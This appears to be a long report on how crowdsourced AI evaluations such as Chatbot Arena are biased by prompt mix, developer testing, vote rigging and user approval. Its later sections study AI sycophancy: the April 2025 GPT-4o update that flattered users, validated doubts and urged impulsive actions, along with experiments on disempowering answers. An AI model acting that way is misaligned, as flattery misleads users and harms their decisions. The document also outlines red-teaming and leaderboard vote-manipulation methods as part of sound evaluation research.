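| Writing | 11.7%, creative writing only | 28.1%, all kinds |

Coding's reported share was six times as large on Chatbot Arena as in ChatGPT, but the categories match only roughly. Arena's label covers any conversation that involves code, while in the ChatGPT study a request to explain a programming concept might count as tutoring, which belongs to practical guidance. Such mismatches could explain the whole gap only if GPT-5 had classified about five of every six coding messages under other topics, which seems unlikely. The two writing figures are not comparable, because ChatGPT's category includes practical texts as well as creative ones, and a request for story ideas may count as practical guidance.

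Part of an apparent change in users' behaviour can also come from a change in the model that labels their prompts. When LMArena replaced its labelling model with a newer one, the share of prompts labelled "instruction following" dropped, mostly because the new model applied the label more strictly. In LMArena's tests, 57% of the old model's "instruction following" labels matched the reference labels, compared with 89% of the new model's. The reference labels required two of four larger models to agree.

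Ordinary use also has no single mix of prompts. The ChatGPT figures exclude business accounts. Entrepreneur contrasts programming's 4.2% share of ChatGPT use with its 33% share of work-related conversations on Anthropic's Claude. The two shares aren't directly comparable, because the ChatGPT figure also includes conversations unrelated to work. Still, Chatbot Arena's prompts may resemble Claude's traffic more closely than ChatGPT's, and they probably contain too little coding for the maker of a coding assistant.

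The mix of prompts also changes over time, both on LMArena and in ordinary use. LMArena observed a substantial rise in coding prompts. Chatterji and colleagues found that messages unrelated to work grew from 53% to more than 70% of all ChatGPT messages. A test set that matched a product's traffic one year could therefore be a poor match the next.

More recent usage studies also have selection problems. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) analysed Australian conversations from WildChat, whose users agreed to share their chats in return for free access to a chatbot. It used OpenAI's own categories, which makes its results more directly comparable with OpenAI's global figures. Practical guidance made up 14.7% of the Australian conversations, against 28.8% globally, while self-expression made up 16.7%, against 7.5%. Australians may use chatbots differently from other people, or WildChat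 users may differ from ordinary users, and the comparison can't separate these explanations.

A separate study with the same main title as the OpenAI paper, *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), collected 202,590 conversations by paying people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to share their chat histories. Two thirds of the participants were men. All the participants did paid online micro-work, so their work-related conversations may not resemble those of other workers.

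*How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) instead classifies conversations by the part of life they serve, such as paid work, schooling or household tasks. A language model first summarises what a user tends to do with AI, and that summary guides the labelling of each conversation. A student and a professional who ask for the same code fall into different categories, so the scheme gives no share of coding conversations to compare with Chatbot Arena's.

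HUMAINE shows that a well-recruited sample can still produce unusual prompts. Information seeking was the main activity in 71.5% of its conversations, personal advice in 10.5%, technical assistance in 2.4%, and project planning and decision support in a combined 5%. That leaves less than 11% for everything else, including writing tasks, which make up 28% of ChatGPT's messages. Participants who agreed to talk to two chatbots for 15 minutes may have had no document to write, and asking a question is the easiest way to start.

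### How a prompt mix can reverse a ranking

Suppose Model A wins 60% of votes against Model B on coding prompts and 45% on everything else. If *c* is the share of coding prompts, A's overall share of the votes is

0.60 × c + 0.45 × (1 − c) = 0.45 + 0.15 × c

On a website where 60% of prompts are about coding, A wins 54% of the votes and ranks above B. In a product where 10% of prompts are about coding, A would win 46.5% and rank below B, even if every voter in both places judged correctly.

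Recruiting a perfect cross-section of the product's users to vote on the website would not prevent this reversal, because the calculation assumes that all voters have the same preferences within each kind of prompt.

In this example the models tie when a third of the prompts concern coding. The measured shares for Chatbot Arena and ChatGPT are both below that, so A would lose under either mix, with 48.9% of the votes under Chatbot Arena's and 45.6% under ChatGPT's. If A is slightly stronger outside coding and wins 48% of the votes on other prompts, the models tie when one sixth of the prompts concern coding. A then wins under Chatbot Arena's mix with 51.1% of the votes and loses under ChatGPT's with 48.5%. On a chess-style rating scale, these two results differ by about 18 points, the same as the gap between first and second place in the ranking of October 2026.

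If one model wins on every kind of prompt, as GPT-4 did against Llama-2-70b on the topics Chiang and colleagues listed, it will rank higher whatever the mix of prompts. The ranking can reverse only when two models are close overall and good at different things. In HUMAINE, for example, Grok 3 ranked second for task performance and reasoning but eighth for communication style.

Separate rankings for each kind of task reduce the problem, since readers can look up the one for their task. Arena now does this even within web development, after sorting more than 250,000 prompts into categories. A company that wants one model for all its tasks must still combine the category rankings, so it needs to know what share of its own prompts falls into each category.

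### The conditions

The same person with the same question may judge a model differently on a test site than in a finished product. Test conversations are typically short. In Chiang and colleagues' data, the average Chatbot Arena conversation had 1.3 turns, and in LMArena's 2025 data only 17.8% of prompts came from conversations with several turns. Such data offer few chances to see a chatbot forget an instruction from 40 messages earlier.

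A product may also store facts about its user from previous weeks. Two anonymous models drawn at random have no such history, so a visitor can't tell which would use it better.

Tests and ordinary products also differ in their system prompts, the instructions a model receives before the user types anything. A product's developer usually writes the system prompt and can tune it to a particular model, while a test may give all models the same one for fairness. Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)* reproduces the one from Arena's web-development test, a prompt that describes each model as an expert programmer and designer and promises a $1 million tip for good work. A model might do better or worse with the instructions its own developer has written for it.

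PRISM went further and told all models to answer in 50 words or fewer. The limit spared participants a lot of reading and kept length from swaying their ratings, but it also hid any advantage a model has in long explanations. Along with the different participants and prompts, this could help explain why the GPT models ranked lower in PRISM than in Chatbot Arena. Comparing the two rankings can't show how much each difference contributed, because all of them changed at once.

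Test sites have changed most in the tools they give models. A chatbot that can search the web or run code may succeed where the same model without tools fails. By June 2026 Arena had an Agent Mode that handled 5 million turns a month, and its coding tests gave models databases, web search and a command line, according to the investment research firm Sacra's *Fullstack Code Arena Data Flywheel*. Chatbot Arena therefore no longer tests models only without tools, though most of the published studies use data from models that had none.

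A real need for the answer is the hardest condition to reproduce in a test. Someone who asks two models for a tenancy agreement to see which writes better will probably never sign it, and so will never discover that a clause is void. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built Copilot Arena to bring real needs into testing. It collects preferences between models from programmers working on their own code. The best models there differed from the best models on preset coding problems, but the tasks and scoring methods differed too, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of real work. Copilot Arena also includes only programmers, so it does not address the difference between their preferences and other people's.

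LMArena has direct evidence that test conditions can change scores. Since a 2025 redesign, visitors can ask a follow-up question after voting. The site then draws two new models and shows both the answer that won the previous round. About 70% of votes in the 2025 data were the first in their session. When LMArena included the later votes, the scores of all Gemini models fell and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose.

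Part of the Gemini models' fall seems to come from this arrangement. Gemini 2.5 Pro declined much less in the second round when the previous answer had come from another Gemini model. The follow-up rounds made Chatbot Arena's conversations longer, and in that respect more realistic, but they also meant that a model could be continuing from another model's answer, which few users of a product ever encounter.

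Casual tests show little difference between models on some qualities. HUMAINE's participants declared a tie in 65% of comparisons when asked which model was better on trust, ethics and safety, but in only 10% when asked to pick an overall winner. Petrova and colleagues suggest that the models may be about equally safe, or that free conversation may rarely give people a reason to notice a difference. They recommend tests built around specific situations, such as requests for high-stakes advice.

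### Volunteers who try to break a system

Some volunteers deliberately try to make a model fail, which is called red-teaming. The hacker conference DEF CON held the largest public red-teaming event in 2023, and around the same time several AI companies began paying outsiders for the faults they find. These participants' prompts are even less like ordinary use than those of Chatbot Arena's visitors, which can be an advantage for detecting failures.

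Suppose volunteers make 10,000 attempts to get a chatbot to give instructions for building a weapon, and 500 of them succeed. Suppose also that one in 10,000 ordinary conversations is such an attempt, and that these attempts succeed equally often. The chatbot then fails in five of every million ordinary conversations, and the volunteers' 5% would overestimate that rate by a factor of 10,000. But the volunteers have given the engineers 500 failures to study, while 10,000 ordinary conversations drawn at random would probably contain none.

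The 5% is a better estimate for attempts by determined attackers than for ordinary use, provided that the volunteers are about as skilled and persistent as those attackers. Participants also find only the failures they look for, so people who spend the day trying to extract weapon instructions will not discover that the system gives a wrong dose for children's medicine.

### Whether crowdsourced evaluation is democratic

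In *Democratic Perspectives and Institutional Capture of Crowdsourced Evaluations*, sarin and Bao call it misleading to say that crowdsourced evaluation "democratizes" AI, as researchers and companies often do because anyone can take part. They argue that participants can contribute only in forms that companies can feed back into development, such as votes and ratings. Participants can't discuss the answers with one another, organise around a shared complaint or dispute the question. A formula then combines their separate opinions, and sarin and Bao deny that it is neutral.

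Their other objection is that the companies gain from the participants' work, much of it unpaid, while the participants have almost no say in how anyone uses the resulting models. The two objections conflict, as sarin and Bao admit. Discussion takes more time than a click, so richer participation would mean more free labour unless the participants also gained some control.

This is mainly an argument about political rights, and a perfect random sample would not resolve it. A company can learn what people prefer from a representative survey without giving them any power over what it does. The word "democratic" also encourages the statistical mistake of assuming that a site open to everyone represents everyone. People who have never heard of Chatbot Arena cast no votes there, and those who use it can vote many times, unlike in an election. One session in the 2025 data ran to 118 votes, and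 LMArena counts each vote in a session towards the scores.

A defender can reply that the realistic alternative to an open site is often a small group chosen by the developer, which covers much less. Chiang and colleagues compared their Chatbot Arena data with a human preference dataset Anthropic published in 2022. Anthropic's dataset had 338,704 conversations from 143 people in one language, while Chatbot Arena's had 243,329 from 90,051 users in 149 languages.

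A large, multilingual crowd is much better for detecting faults than for estimating how much they matter in ordinary use. A team of 143 English speakers would almost certainly miss a fault that appears only in Hungarian, whereas a crowd that writes in 149 languages might find it. But 90,051 users can include speakers of every major language and still include them in the wrong proportions. If Hungarian speakers cast one in a thousand of the votes on the site but account for one in fifty of a product's conversations, a model's poor Hungarian will barely lower its ranking, even though it will noticeably worsen the model's performance in the product.

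## How developers' choices and organised voting distort open rankings

Developers' choices and organised voting can skew an open ranking, as can the mix of voters and prompts. Companies with models on Chatbot Arena choose which models to enter and, before release, which results to make public. Groups of voters can try to push a model up or down.

The companies' role attracted wide attention in April 2025, when Meta released its Llama 4 models and one of them took second place on LMArena (now Arena). The Dutch technology site Tweakers reported in *Meta gebruikte aparte versie van Llama 4 om hoog te scoren* that the ranked model was a different version from the public one. Meta had tuned the ranked version to produce answers that people prefer. The company had disclosed this in small print, and no explicit rule forbade it. In a statement that the programmer Willison (2025) quoted on his blog,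 LMArena wrote that Meta should have made the customisation clearer, and promised to update its own policies and rank the public version too.

### Private testing before release

Meta had also tested many other versions before the launch. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) combined records of about 2 million comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. They also collected about 5,800 comparisons from the site themselves from January to March 2025, which included unreleased models competing under temporary names. They traced 27 of these models to Meta, 10 to Google and none to academic laboratories. A developer could see each version's score privately without having to publish it.

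Staff of Cohere led the study and had a commercial interest in the outcome. Cohere enters its own models on the site, and the staff began the study after noticing that one of these models appeared in fewer comparisons than proprietary models did. Arena disputed several of the paper's claims in a point-by-point reply, but not the count of 27. It also said that it had tested nine unreleased Cohere models since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues count four unreleased Cohere models on the main ranking and describe them as experiments for the study.

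Arena also denied that private testing was an unstated policy. The general rule was public, since Willison (2024) had quoted it a year earlier, but the passage he quoted only allowed developers to test unreleased models anonymously. It didn't mention that a company could test many versions and publish only the best score. Arena promised to state explicitly that developers may test several versions.

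### Why the best of 27 scores too high

Suppose a developer enters 27 versions of a model, each with a true score of 1,400. Because the number of votes is limited, each measured score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points. Some versions will score above 1,400 by chance and others below. The developer publishes the highest score and discards the rest.

If the errors follow a normal distribution, the largest of 27 will on average be about 2.0 standard deviations above zero. The published score will therefore average about 1,420, which is 20 points too high, even though every vote was honest. The inflation depends on the number of versions:

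| Versions tested | Average inflation of the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 points |
| 2 | 5.6 points |
| 5 | 11.6 points |
| 10 | 15.4 points |
| 27 | 20.0 points |
| 50 | 22.5 points |

The first few versions add most of the inflation. Four times as many votes per version would halve every figure in the table.

An error of 10 points is realistic. On a chess-style scale, the standard error of a model's rating against evenly matched opponents is about 347 points divided by the square root of its number of votes, or 10 points at about 1,200 votes. Arena requires at least 1,000 votes. An inflation of 20 points would have exceeded the 18-point gap between first and second place in October 2026.

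Singh and colleagues' own simulation is less reliable. They report a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Arena correctly objected that the gain depends on how widely the researchers chose to spread the versions' scores. In its own analysis, Arena found that scores were inflated by about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. The calculation above gives about 14 points for that case, so Arena's figure is plausible.

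Singh and colleagues also tried the strategy on the real site by entering two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the confidence intervals overlapped, so the difference was within the expected noise. That is true, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer can still benefit from noise by publishing the higher of two scores.

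Real versions differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is usually real. Suppose the true scores of the 27 versions also vary, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of about 14 points (the square root of 10² + 10²), and the best will on average score 28 points above the versions' mean. On average, 14 of those points reflect better quality and 14 are luck, so the published score is 14 points too high, compared with 20 if the versions were equally good. If the true scores had a standard deviation of 30 points, the winner's lead would average about 63 points, of which only 6 would be luck.

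Cohere entered two versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B in Chatbot Arena, each slightly better than the other on some benchmarks. They scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. A developer who could enter only one version would have had to choose without knowing which one visitors preferred. This supports Arena's defence that private testing helps developers find their best models, although "best" here means most popular with Chatbot Arena's visitors on the prompts they write.

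Votes cast after release are not inflated by the luck that influenced the developer's choice, because that choice has already been made. If the site pools them with the earlier votes, they reduce the error without eliminating it. For example, if the first 1,200 votes gave a score 20 points too high, the pooled score would still be about 7.5 points too high after 2,000 new votes. Discarding the earlier votes would remove the error at once.

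### Unequal shares of the data

Developers can also use the site's prompts to improve their models. Singh and colleagues estimated each developer's share of the data from the share of comparisons that included its models. Google had 19.2% and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, had 29.7% between them, and 41 models that the study classed as fully open-source had 8.9%.

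One reason was that the site showed some models far more often than others. A single Google or OpenAI model took part in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, while the highest figure for the small company Reka was 3.3%. Arena said it favours leading models to give visitors a better experience. It also said that open models accounted for 40.9% of the total and that the paper had left out open-weight models such as Llama. But the paper's two open categories add up to 38.6%, so the two sides disagree mainly about which models count as open.

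Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model for the same number of steps, with 0%, 30% or 70% of the training examples taken from Chatbot Arena. Each copy answered the 500 prompts of ArenaHard, a fixed test drawn from the site's harder questions, and GPT-4o judged its answers against those of Llama-3.1-8B. The win rate rose from 23.5% without Arena data to 42.7% with 30% and 49.9% with 70%.

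Arena objected that the test used no human votes and so cannot show a gain on Chatbot Arena itself. ArenaHard results correlate closely with the site's ranking (98.6%), but the correlation may be weaker for a model trained on the site's own prompts. Singh and colleagues also argue that the gain was specific to Arena, because the model scored slightly lower on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test (65.9% instead of 66.5%). But MMLU doesn't test conversation, so the Arena data may have improved the model's answers to chat prompts in general.

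Some site-specific advantage is still likely, because visitors' prompts repeat. About a fifth of the prompts in an average month were exact or near duplicates among the 197,217 conversations that the site sent to Cohere, and 7.3% of the December 2024 prompts reappeared word for word in January.

The site also decides when to stop showing a model. Singh and colleagues found that it had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. A retired model's score reflects the prompts users sent while it was being shown, but the mix of prompts keeps changing. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, retiring one model as the tasks shifted produced a completely different ranking. Arena gives extra weight to rarely shown pairs, but this can't correct the problem because a retired model has no votes on the newer prompts.

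### Rankings that depend on a few votes

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) investigated how few votes need to be removed to change which model ranks first. There are too many possible sets of votes to check them all, so they estimated each vote's influence on the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and recalculated the ranking. In a set of 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes, removing two was enough to put GPT-4-1106-preview ahead of GPT-4-0125-preview.

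In both votes, GPT-4-1106-preview had lost to a much weaker model, ranked 43rd in one case and 45th in the other. Such upsets have an unusually large effect in the Bradley-Terry model, the formula behind the ranking, because each vote moves a score in proportion to the difference between the result and the prediction. A loss counts 0.95 against a model with a predicted 95% chance of winning, but only 0.5 against one with a 50% chance.

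Huang and colleagues searched for the votes whose removal would do most to change the winner. Removing two votes at random would almost never have changed it, so their result mainly shows that the two GPT-4 versions were practically tied. Arena also publishes ranks based on confidence intervals, which let close models share a place, but these were fragile too. In some of the datasets, a model that held first place alone no longer did after a small fraction of the votes was removed.

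Other rankings were harder to change, though in most of them a small share of the votes could still change the leader. It took 28 of 29,845 votes on Arena's ranking for image questions and 61 of 24,469 on its ranking for web search. On MT-bench, where experts judge answers to 80 prepared questions, it took 92 of 3,355, or 2.7%. Huang and colleagues credit the experts and the carefully prepared questions, but MT-bench compares only six models, so larger gaps between them may also explain the result.

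Huang and colleagues suggest asking voters how confident they are, checking the quality of votes and filtering out prompts that reveal little about the models. Filtering would make the ranking more stable, but it could also make the prompts less representative of ordinary use. If most people ask questions that two models answer equally well, a near tie is the right result for those people.

### Organised voting

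Chatbot Arena keeps its models anonymous, which makes it harder for voters to favour one of them. Two teams nevertheless showed that people can often identify a model from its answers. Both then simulated dishonest voting offline, using about 1.7 million past votes.

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) estimated that 696 dishonest votes would lift the second-placed model to first, and that 3,127 would do the same for the fifth-placed model. Casting those votes would take about 45,000 and 206,000 conversations respectively, because the favoured model appears in only a few of them. Low-ranked models had fewer honest votes and were easier to move. The last of 129 models could rise four places with 381 votes.

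Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) found in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* that an attacker can also raise a model's rank by voting on comparisons between other models, because the formula links all the scores. In their simulations, hundreds of votes could be enough to improve a model's rank. With 20,000 votes, this method raised models by about 10 places on average, compared with 4 when the attacker voted only on comparisons that included the favoured model.

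These results show what could happen. Chatbot Arena's developers worked with the first team on defences and said in that paper that they knew of no real attempts. The site already had bot protection, limits on how often people could vote and checks for malicious users, and the developers were adding logins and CAPTCHAs. These measures can't stop a determined group with many accounts, but they make an attack more expensive.

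Some defences can also introduce selection bias. The first team warns that requiring a login may change how people use the site. It also tested a detector that flags users whose votes differ from the usual pattern, but an attacker who imitated ordinary voters could avoid it. Min and colleagues tried discarding votes for a model if its chance of winning, based on past results, was below 30%, but the more efficient attacks still raised their target model six or seven places. The filter would also remove honest votes from people with unusual needs, such as speakers of a language that the favoured model handles badly.

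### Which criticisms still apply in 2026

Arena accepted some of the criticisms. LMArena (2025) made the first changes in its policy of 8 September 2025, and Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation* gives the more recent rules, which adopt only part of what Singh and colleagues recommended.

| Recommendation by Singh and colleagues | Arena's policy in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Publish the score of every version tested | Scores of unreleased versions stay private, and developers may withdraw them |
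| Limit private versions, for example to three at a time | Developers may test several, with no fixed limit |
| Retire equal shares of proprietary and open models | No such rule |
| Show models mainly where their scores are uncertain | Models usually have equal chances, with adjustments |
| List all retired models | Adopted |

A developer can therefore still test many versions and release the one that scored highest. Arena now marks the score of any model it tested before release as preliminary until it has "enough" fresh votes. In its 2025 reply, Arena had promised 2,000 fresh votes, but only where a developer had tested more than 10 versions in parallel. The policy doesn't require Arena to discard the earlier votes, so some of the inflation may remain after the label is removed. Arena has occasionally recalculated a score from later votes alone. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*,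 it did so in July 2026 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on four of its rankings.

The rules now cover cases like Llama 4 more directly. Under the policy of 30 April 2026, Arena may list a score shortly before a model's general release, but the developer must confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. If they differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it.

More votes should also reduce how much models gain from luck. Since May 2026 Arena has counted votes from an experiment that turns 10% of its ordinary chat sessions into comparisons. Prompts in these sessions are longer, harder and more often about coding, so the experiment changes the mix of prompts as well as the number of votes. Arena found that voters in these sessions favoured the answer on the left, and that models did better when an earlier answer came from the same company. It added a correction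 for each bias to the formula.

The criticism about data remains largely valid. The shares that Singh and colleagues estimated may have changed since Arena moved towards equal chances for public models. But Arena still gives developers conversation data from tests of their unreleased models, so testing more versions can still bring in more data. When Cohere went from one version to three for the study, the share of the site's prompts it collected rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

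## What a rating records and what it misses

If every user rated every answer honestly, there would be no selection bias, because the sample would be the whole target population. But the ratings would still record only whether users approved of each answer when they read it, and people can approve of an answer that is wrong, unsafe or bad for them a month later. This gap between approval and quality is a measurement problem, so a higher response rate doesn't reduce it.

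Measurement error, which outweighed selection bias in the BlenderBot 3 ratings, can also differ between two versions of a system. Suppose the old version is wrong in 10% of conversations and users recognise half of those errors. The new version is wrong in 12%, but its arguments are so fluent that users recognise only a quarter. If everyone votes and users give a thumbs-down only when they recognise an error, the thumbs-down rate falls from 5% to 3%. An A/B test would therefore favour the worse version, even with random assignment and a 100% response rate.

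### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's flagship model, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. According to OpenAI's account of the episode, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

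OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights shape the finished model. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It combined this with other changes, including updates to memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial on its own.

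OpenAI's automated tests before release generally looked good, and the small number of users in an A/B test seemed to like the new version. Its A/B tests measure thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Some expert testers, however, said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not explicitly name sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o before, but none of its release tests measured it. The company had to choose between the testers' impressions and the favourable numbers, and it released the update.

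The rollout started on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI then monitored early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, and by Sunday it was clear the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's account of what it added to the training, what its tests showed and why it went ahead is probably reliable, because it knows these things first-hand. It is more tentative about the cause. Its "early assessment" is that the changes may together have made the model sycophantic. It believes that they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs data "likely" amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. Retraining the model without the thumbs signal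 would have tested this directly, but OpenAI did not report doing so.

The AI researcher Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, infers that OpenAI trained a separate model to predict users' clicks, and that GPT-4o then learned too well how to get high scores from it. His inference is plausible, but he had no inside knowledge of the training. He also cites the researcher John Schulman's remark that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer. Users do both when they click thumbs up or down or vote on Chatbot Arena.

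OpenAI also used feedback to decide whether to launch, and the evidence for its role there is firmer, because OpenAI says it launched because of positive signals from users. Even if the sycophancy had come entirely from some other change in training, the test users would probably have liked it just as much. Using the same kind of feedback for training and testing makes the problem worse. A model trained to get thumbs-up clicks will tend to do well in a test that counts them, so the test is no longer an independent check on the training.

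Lambert suggests that the new version may have been a better assistant in most conversations and failed only in personal reflection and debate. In that case, the A/B result could have been an accurate average. If 95% of conversations improve a little and 5% get seriously worse, average approval may well rise, especially if the people in those worse conversations enjoy being agreed with. OpenAI has since said that it will block a launch over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good, and that it is adding tests for sycophancy to its release process.

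### Approval of harmful or wrong answers

OpenAI published no figures from its A/B test, so the episode does not show how strongly users prefer flattery. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured this in two experiments, reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute in which online commenters had judged them to be in the wrong, then read an AI answer that either took their side or agreed with the commenters. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers randomly assigned people to the sycophantic or non-sycophantic version and asked all of them for ratings, so the result does not depend on who chose to give feedback.

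Participants in both experiments rated the sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality, or roughly half a point on a seven-point scale. They also trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. But its answers made them surer that they were in the right (by 62% in the imagined disputes and 25% in the real ones) and less willing to apologise or make amends (by 28% and 10%). A later version in *Science* (Cheng and colleagues, 2026), with three experiments and 2,405 participants, also found that sycophantic AI made people less willing to take responsibility.

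Whether this counts as harm depends partly on who was at fault. For the imagined disputes, the researchers relied on an online crowd's verdict. For the real conflicts, they had only the participants' side, and some participants may have been right not to apologise. The experiments also measured what people said they would do, not what they did. But the experiments do establish that flattery by itself raises ratings, which a developer's usual feedback data cannot show.

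*Who's in Charge?* looked for a similar pattern in real conversations with Anthropic's Claude. It studied "disempowerment", in which a conversation leads someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgments that are not really their own, or act against their values. The researchers could rarely see what users believed or did afterwards, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. Examples include a chatbot confirming a user's belief in a conspiracy against them, or writing every message a user sends to a partner.

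The study covered 1.5 million conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. A small Claude model discarded irrelevant ones, such as purely technical requests, and a larger one graded the rest from "none" to "severe". Severe potential for distorted beliefs, the most common of the three severe types, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such conversations daily. Moderate or severe potential of any type was more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle (about 8%) than in those about software (below 1%).

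A reader commenting on *Disempowerment patterns in real world AI usage*, a summary of the study, questions whether anyone can measure such low rates, since the grader's errors could outnumber the true cases. If the grader wrongly marked one in 1,300 harmless conversations as severe, those errors alone would produce the reported rate of 0.076%. The researchers found that over 95% of its grades were within one level of human grades. On a four-level scale, that check counts a moderate case marked "severe" as agreement, so it does not settle the objection.

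To study approval, the researchers applied the same grading to a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Interactions with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the overall average. This held for all three types and was consistent across subject areas. Random grading errors would not explain the difference, because they would mix ordinary conversations into the flagged group and bring its approval rate closer to the average.

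Ratings differed when the conversation showed signs that the harm had happened. According to the summary, users tend to rate such exchanges poorly once they appear to have acted on them. In the study, that was true of distorted actions and value judgments, where approval was well below average, but users who had apparently adopted false beliefs still gave more thumbs-up than average. Part of this contrast comes from the method, because the signs of a distorted action often included an expression of regret. Users who have just expressed regret are unlikely to click thumbs-up, and those who have come to believe in a conspiracy would not yet feel that regret.

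These results are weaker evidence of cause than the experiments are. The ratings come only from people who chose to give them, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more cautious answer. People who ask a chatbot to make their romantic decisions may already be more enthusiastic about it. Some may also have good reasons to want a direct answer, and the researchers accept that the ratings could reflect a lasting wish to defer to the AI.

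The study also tested whether training on preferences would necessarily reinforce the behaviour. Anthropic trains preference models to score answers for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The researchers wrote 360 prompts designed to invite disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each and selected the one a preference model scored highest. The selected answers were disempowering about as often as answers chosen at random. Selecting by the model's scores therefore did not favour disempowering answers, as users seemed to, but it did not reduce them either.

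### Failures that users do not notice

A user who senses that something is wrong can at least complain. The number of reports about a fault is roughly

reports = conversations × failure rate × share noticed × share of noticed failures reported

If users never notice a failure, they never report it, however many users there are. Suppose one fault occurs in one of every million conversations, and users always notice it and report it a tenth of the time. Over 100 million conversations, it produces about ten reports. Another fault occurs in one of every thousand conversations, but nobody recognises it, so it affects 100,000 conversations and produces no reports. A team relying on user reports would fix the first fault and miss the second, which is a thousand times more common.

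Users miss failures for different reasons. Someone who asks for a translation into Korean because they don't speak it cannot check the result. The person harmed may not be the user, as when a manager asks a chatbot to summarise job applications and it leaves out a candidate's best qualification. Some failures show up only when many conversations are compared. If a chatbot suggested slightly lower salary demands to women than to men, each woman would see a reasonable figure. Some users discover the error weeks later, when few would go back to change a thumbs-up.

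Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, tried to measure how many failures leave no trace in what users write. They used newer AI models to look for failures in 100,000 English conversations from the WildChat collection, from 2023 and 2024. The models found failures in 62,557 of them. In 79% of these, the user gave no overt sign of a problem, in 12% the failure was visible, and 9% were mixed. The invisible failures included confident wrong answers that the user accepted, and plausible answers to a question the user hadn't meant to ask.

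The 79% figure probably overstates how often users are fooled. An "invisible" failure in this study is one the user did not mention, and the most common kind was an abrupt end to the conversation. Some of those users may have seen at once that the answer was useless and left, which is non-response. In 63% of the conversations, the user sent only one message and so wrote nothing after seeing the answer. Among longer conversations, the invisible share was 50%.

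The labels are uncertain too, because no human checked most of the conversations. Two AI models agreed on 94% of cases when both were given the same short list of warning signs that AI models had extracted from each conversation, but on only 86% when they read just the conversations. Potts and Sudhof also had four more recent models answer 2,000 of the old prompts, and concluded that failures had become much rarer but that the vast majority were still invisible. The drop in failures is informative, but the design almost guaranteed that the remaining failures would be invisible, because no user saw the new answers or could object to them.

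### Users' standards rise

Even when users notice everything, the meaning of a rating can change. People judge a model against what they expected, so they may complain more as their expectations rise, even if the model has not changed. In other cases the model has got worse. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) separated the two by studying Chatbot Arena votes on models that stayed the same. It included only versions that a company had published as fixed or whose downloadable files could not change, which left 1,260,967 blind votes on 2,231 pairs of models, cast between May 2023 and August 2024.

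Their model of a vote has three quantities. The voter perceives the two answers as having qualities *q*_A and *q*_B, and has a threshold *r* that an answer must reach to be acceptable. The voter chooses "both are bad" if

max(*q*_A, *q*_B) < *r*

and otherwise picks the better answer. If the answers have qualities 6 and 4 and the threshold is 5, A wins. If the threshold later rises to 7, the same voter rejects both answers, although A is still better than B. Closer scrutiny has the same effect, because a voter who spots more flaws perceives both qualities as lower. Chen and colleagues call people "pickier" in either case, since the votes cannot distinguish between them.

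People did become harsher. For the same pair of unchanged models, the share of "both are bad" votes, which averaged 17.1%, rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. The share rose for all fourteen pairs that had at least 50 votes in both 2023 and 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

The choice between the two answers was much more stable. From January to August 2024, the share of decisive votes won by the stronger model showed no trend (0.00 points a month, with a standard error of 0.13), while "both are bad" votes rose by 1.91 points a month. The stronger model's share had fallen by up to 9 points during 2023, when there were few votes on a small set of models, before levelling off. The evidence that relative judgments held steady therefore comes from 2024, which supplied 92% of the votes.

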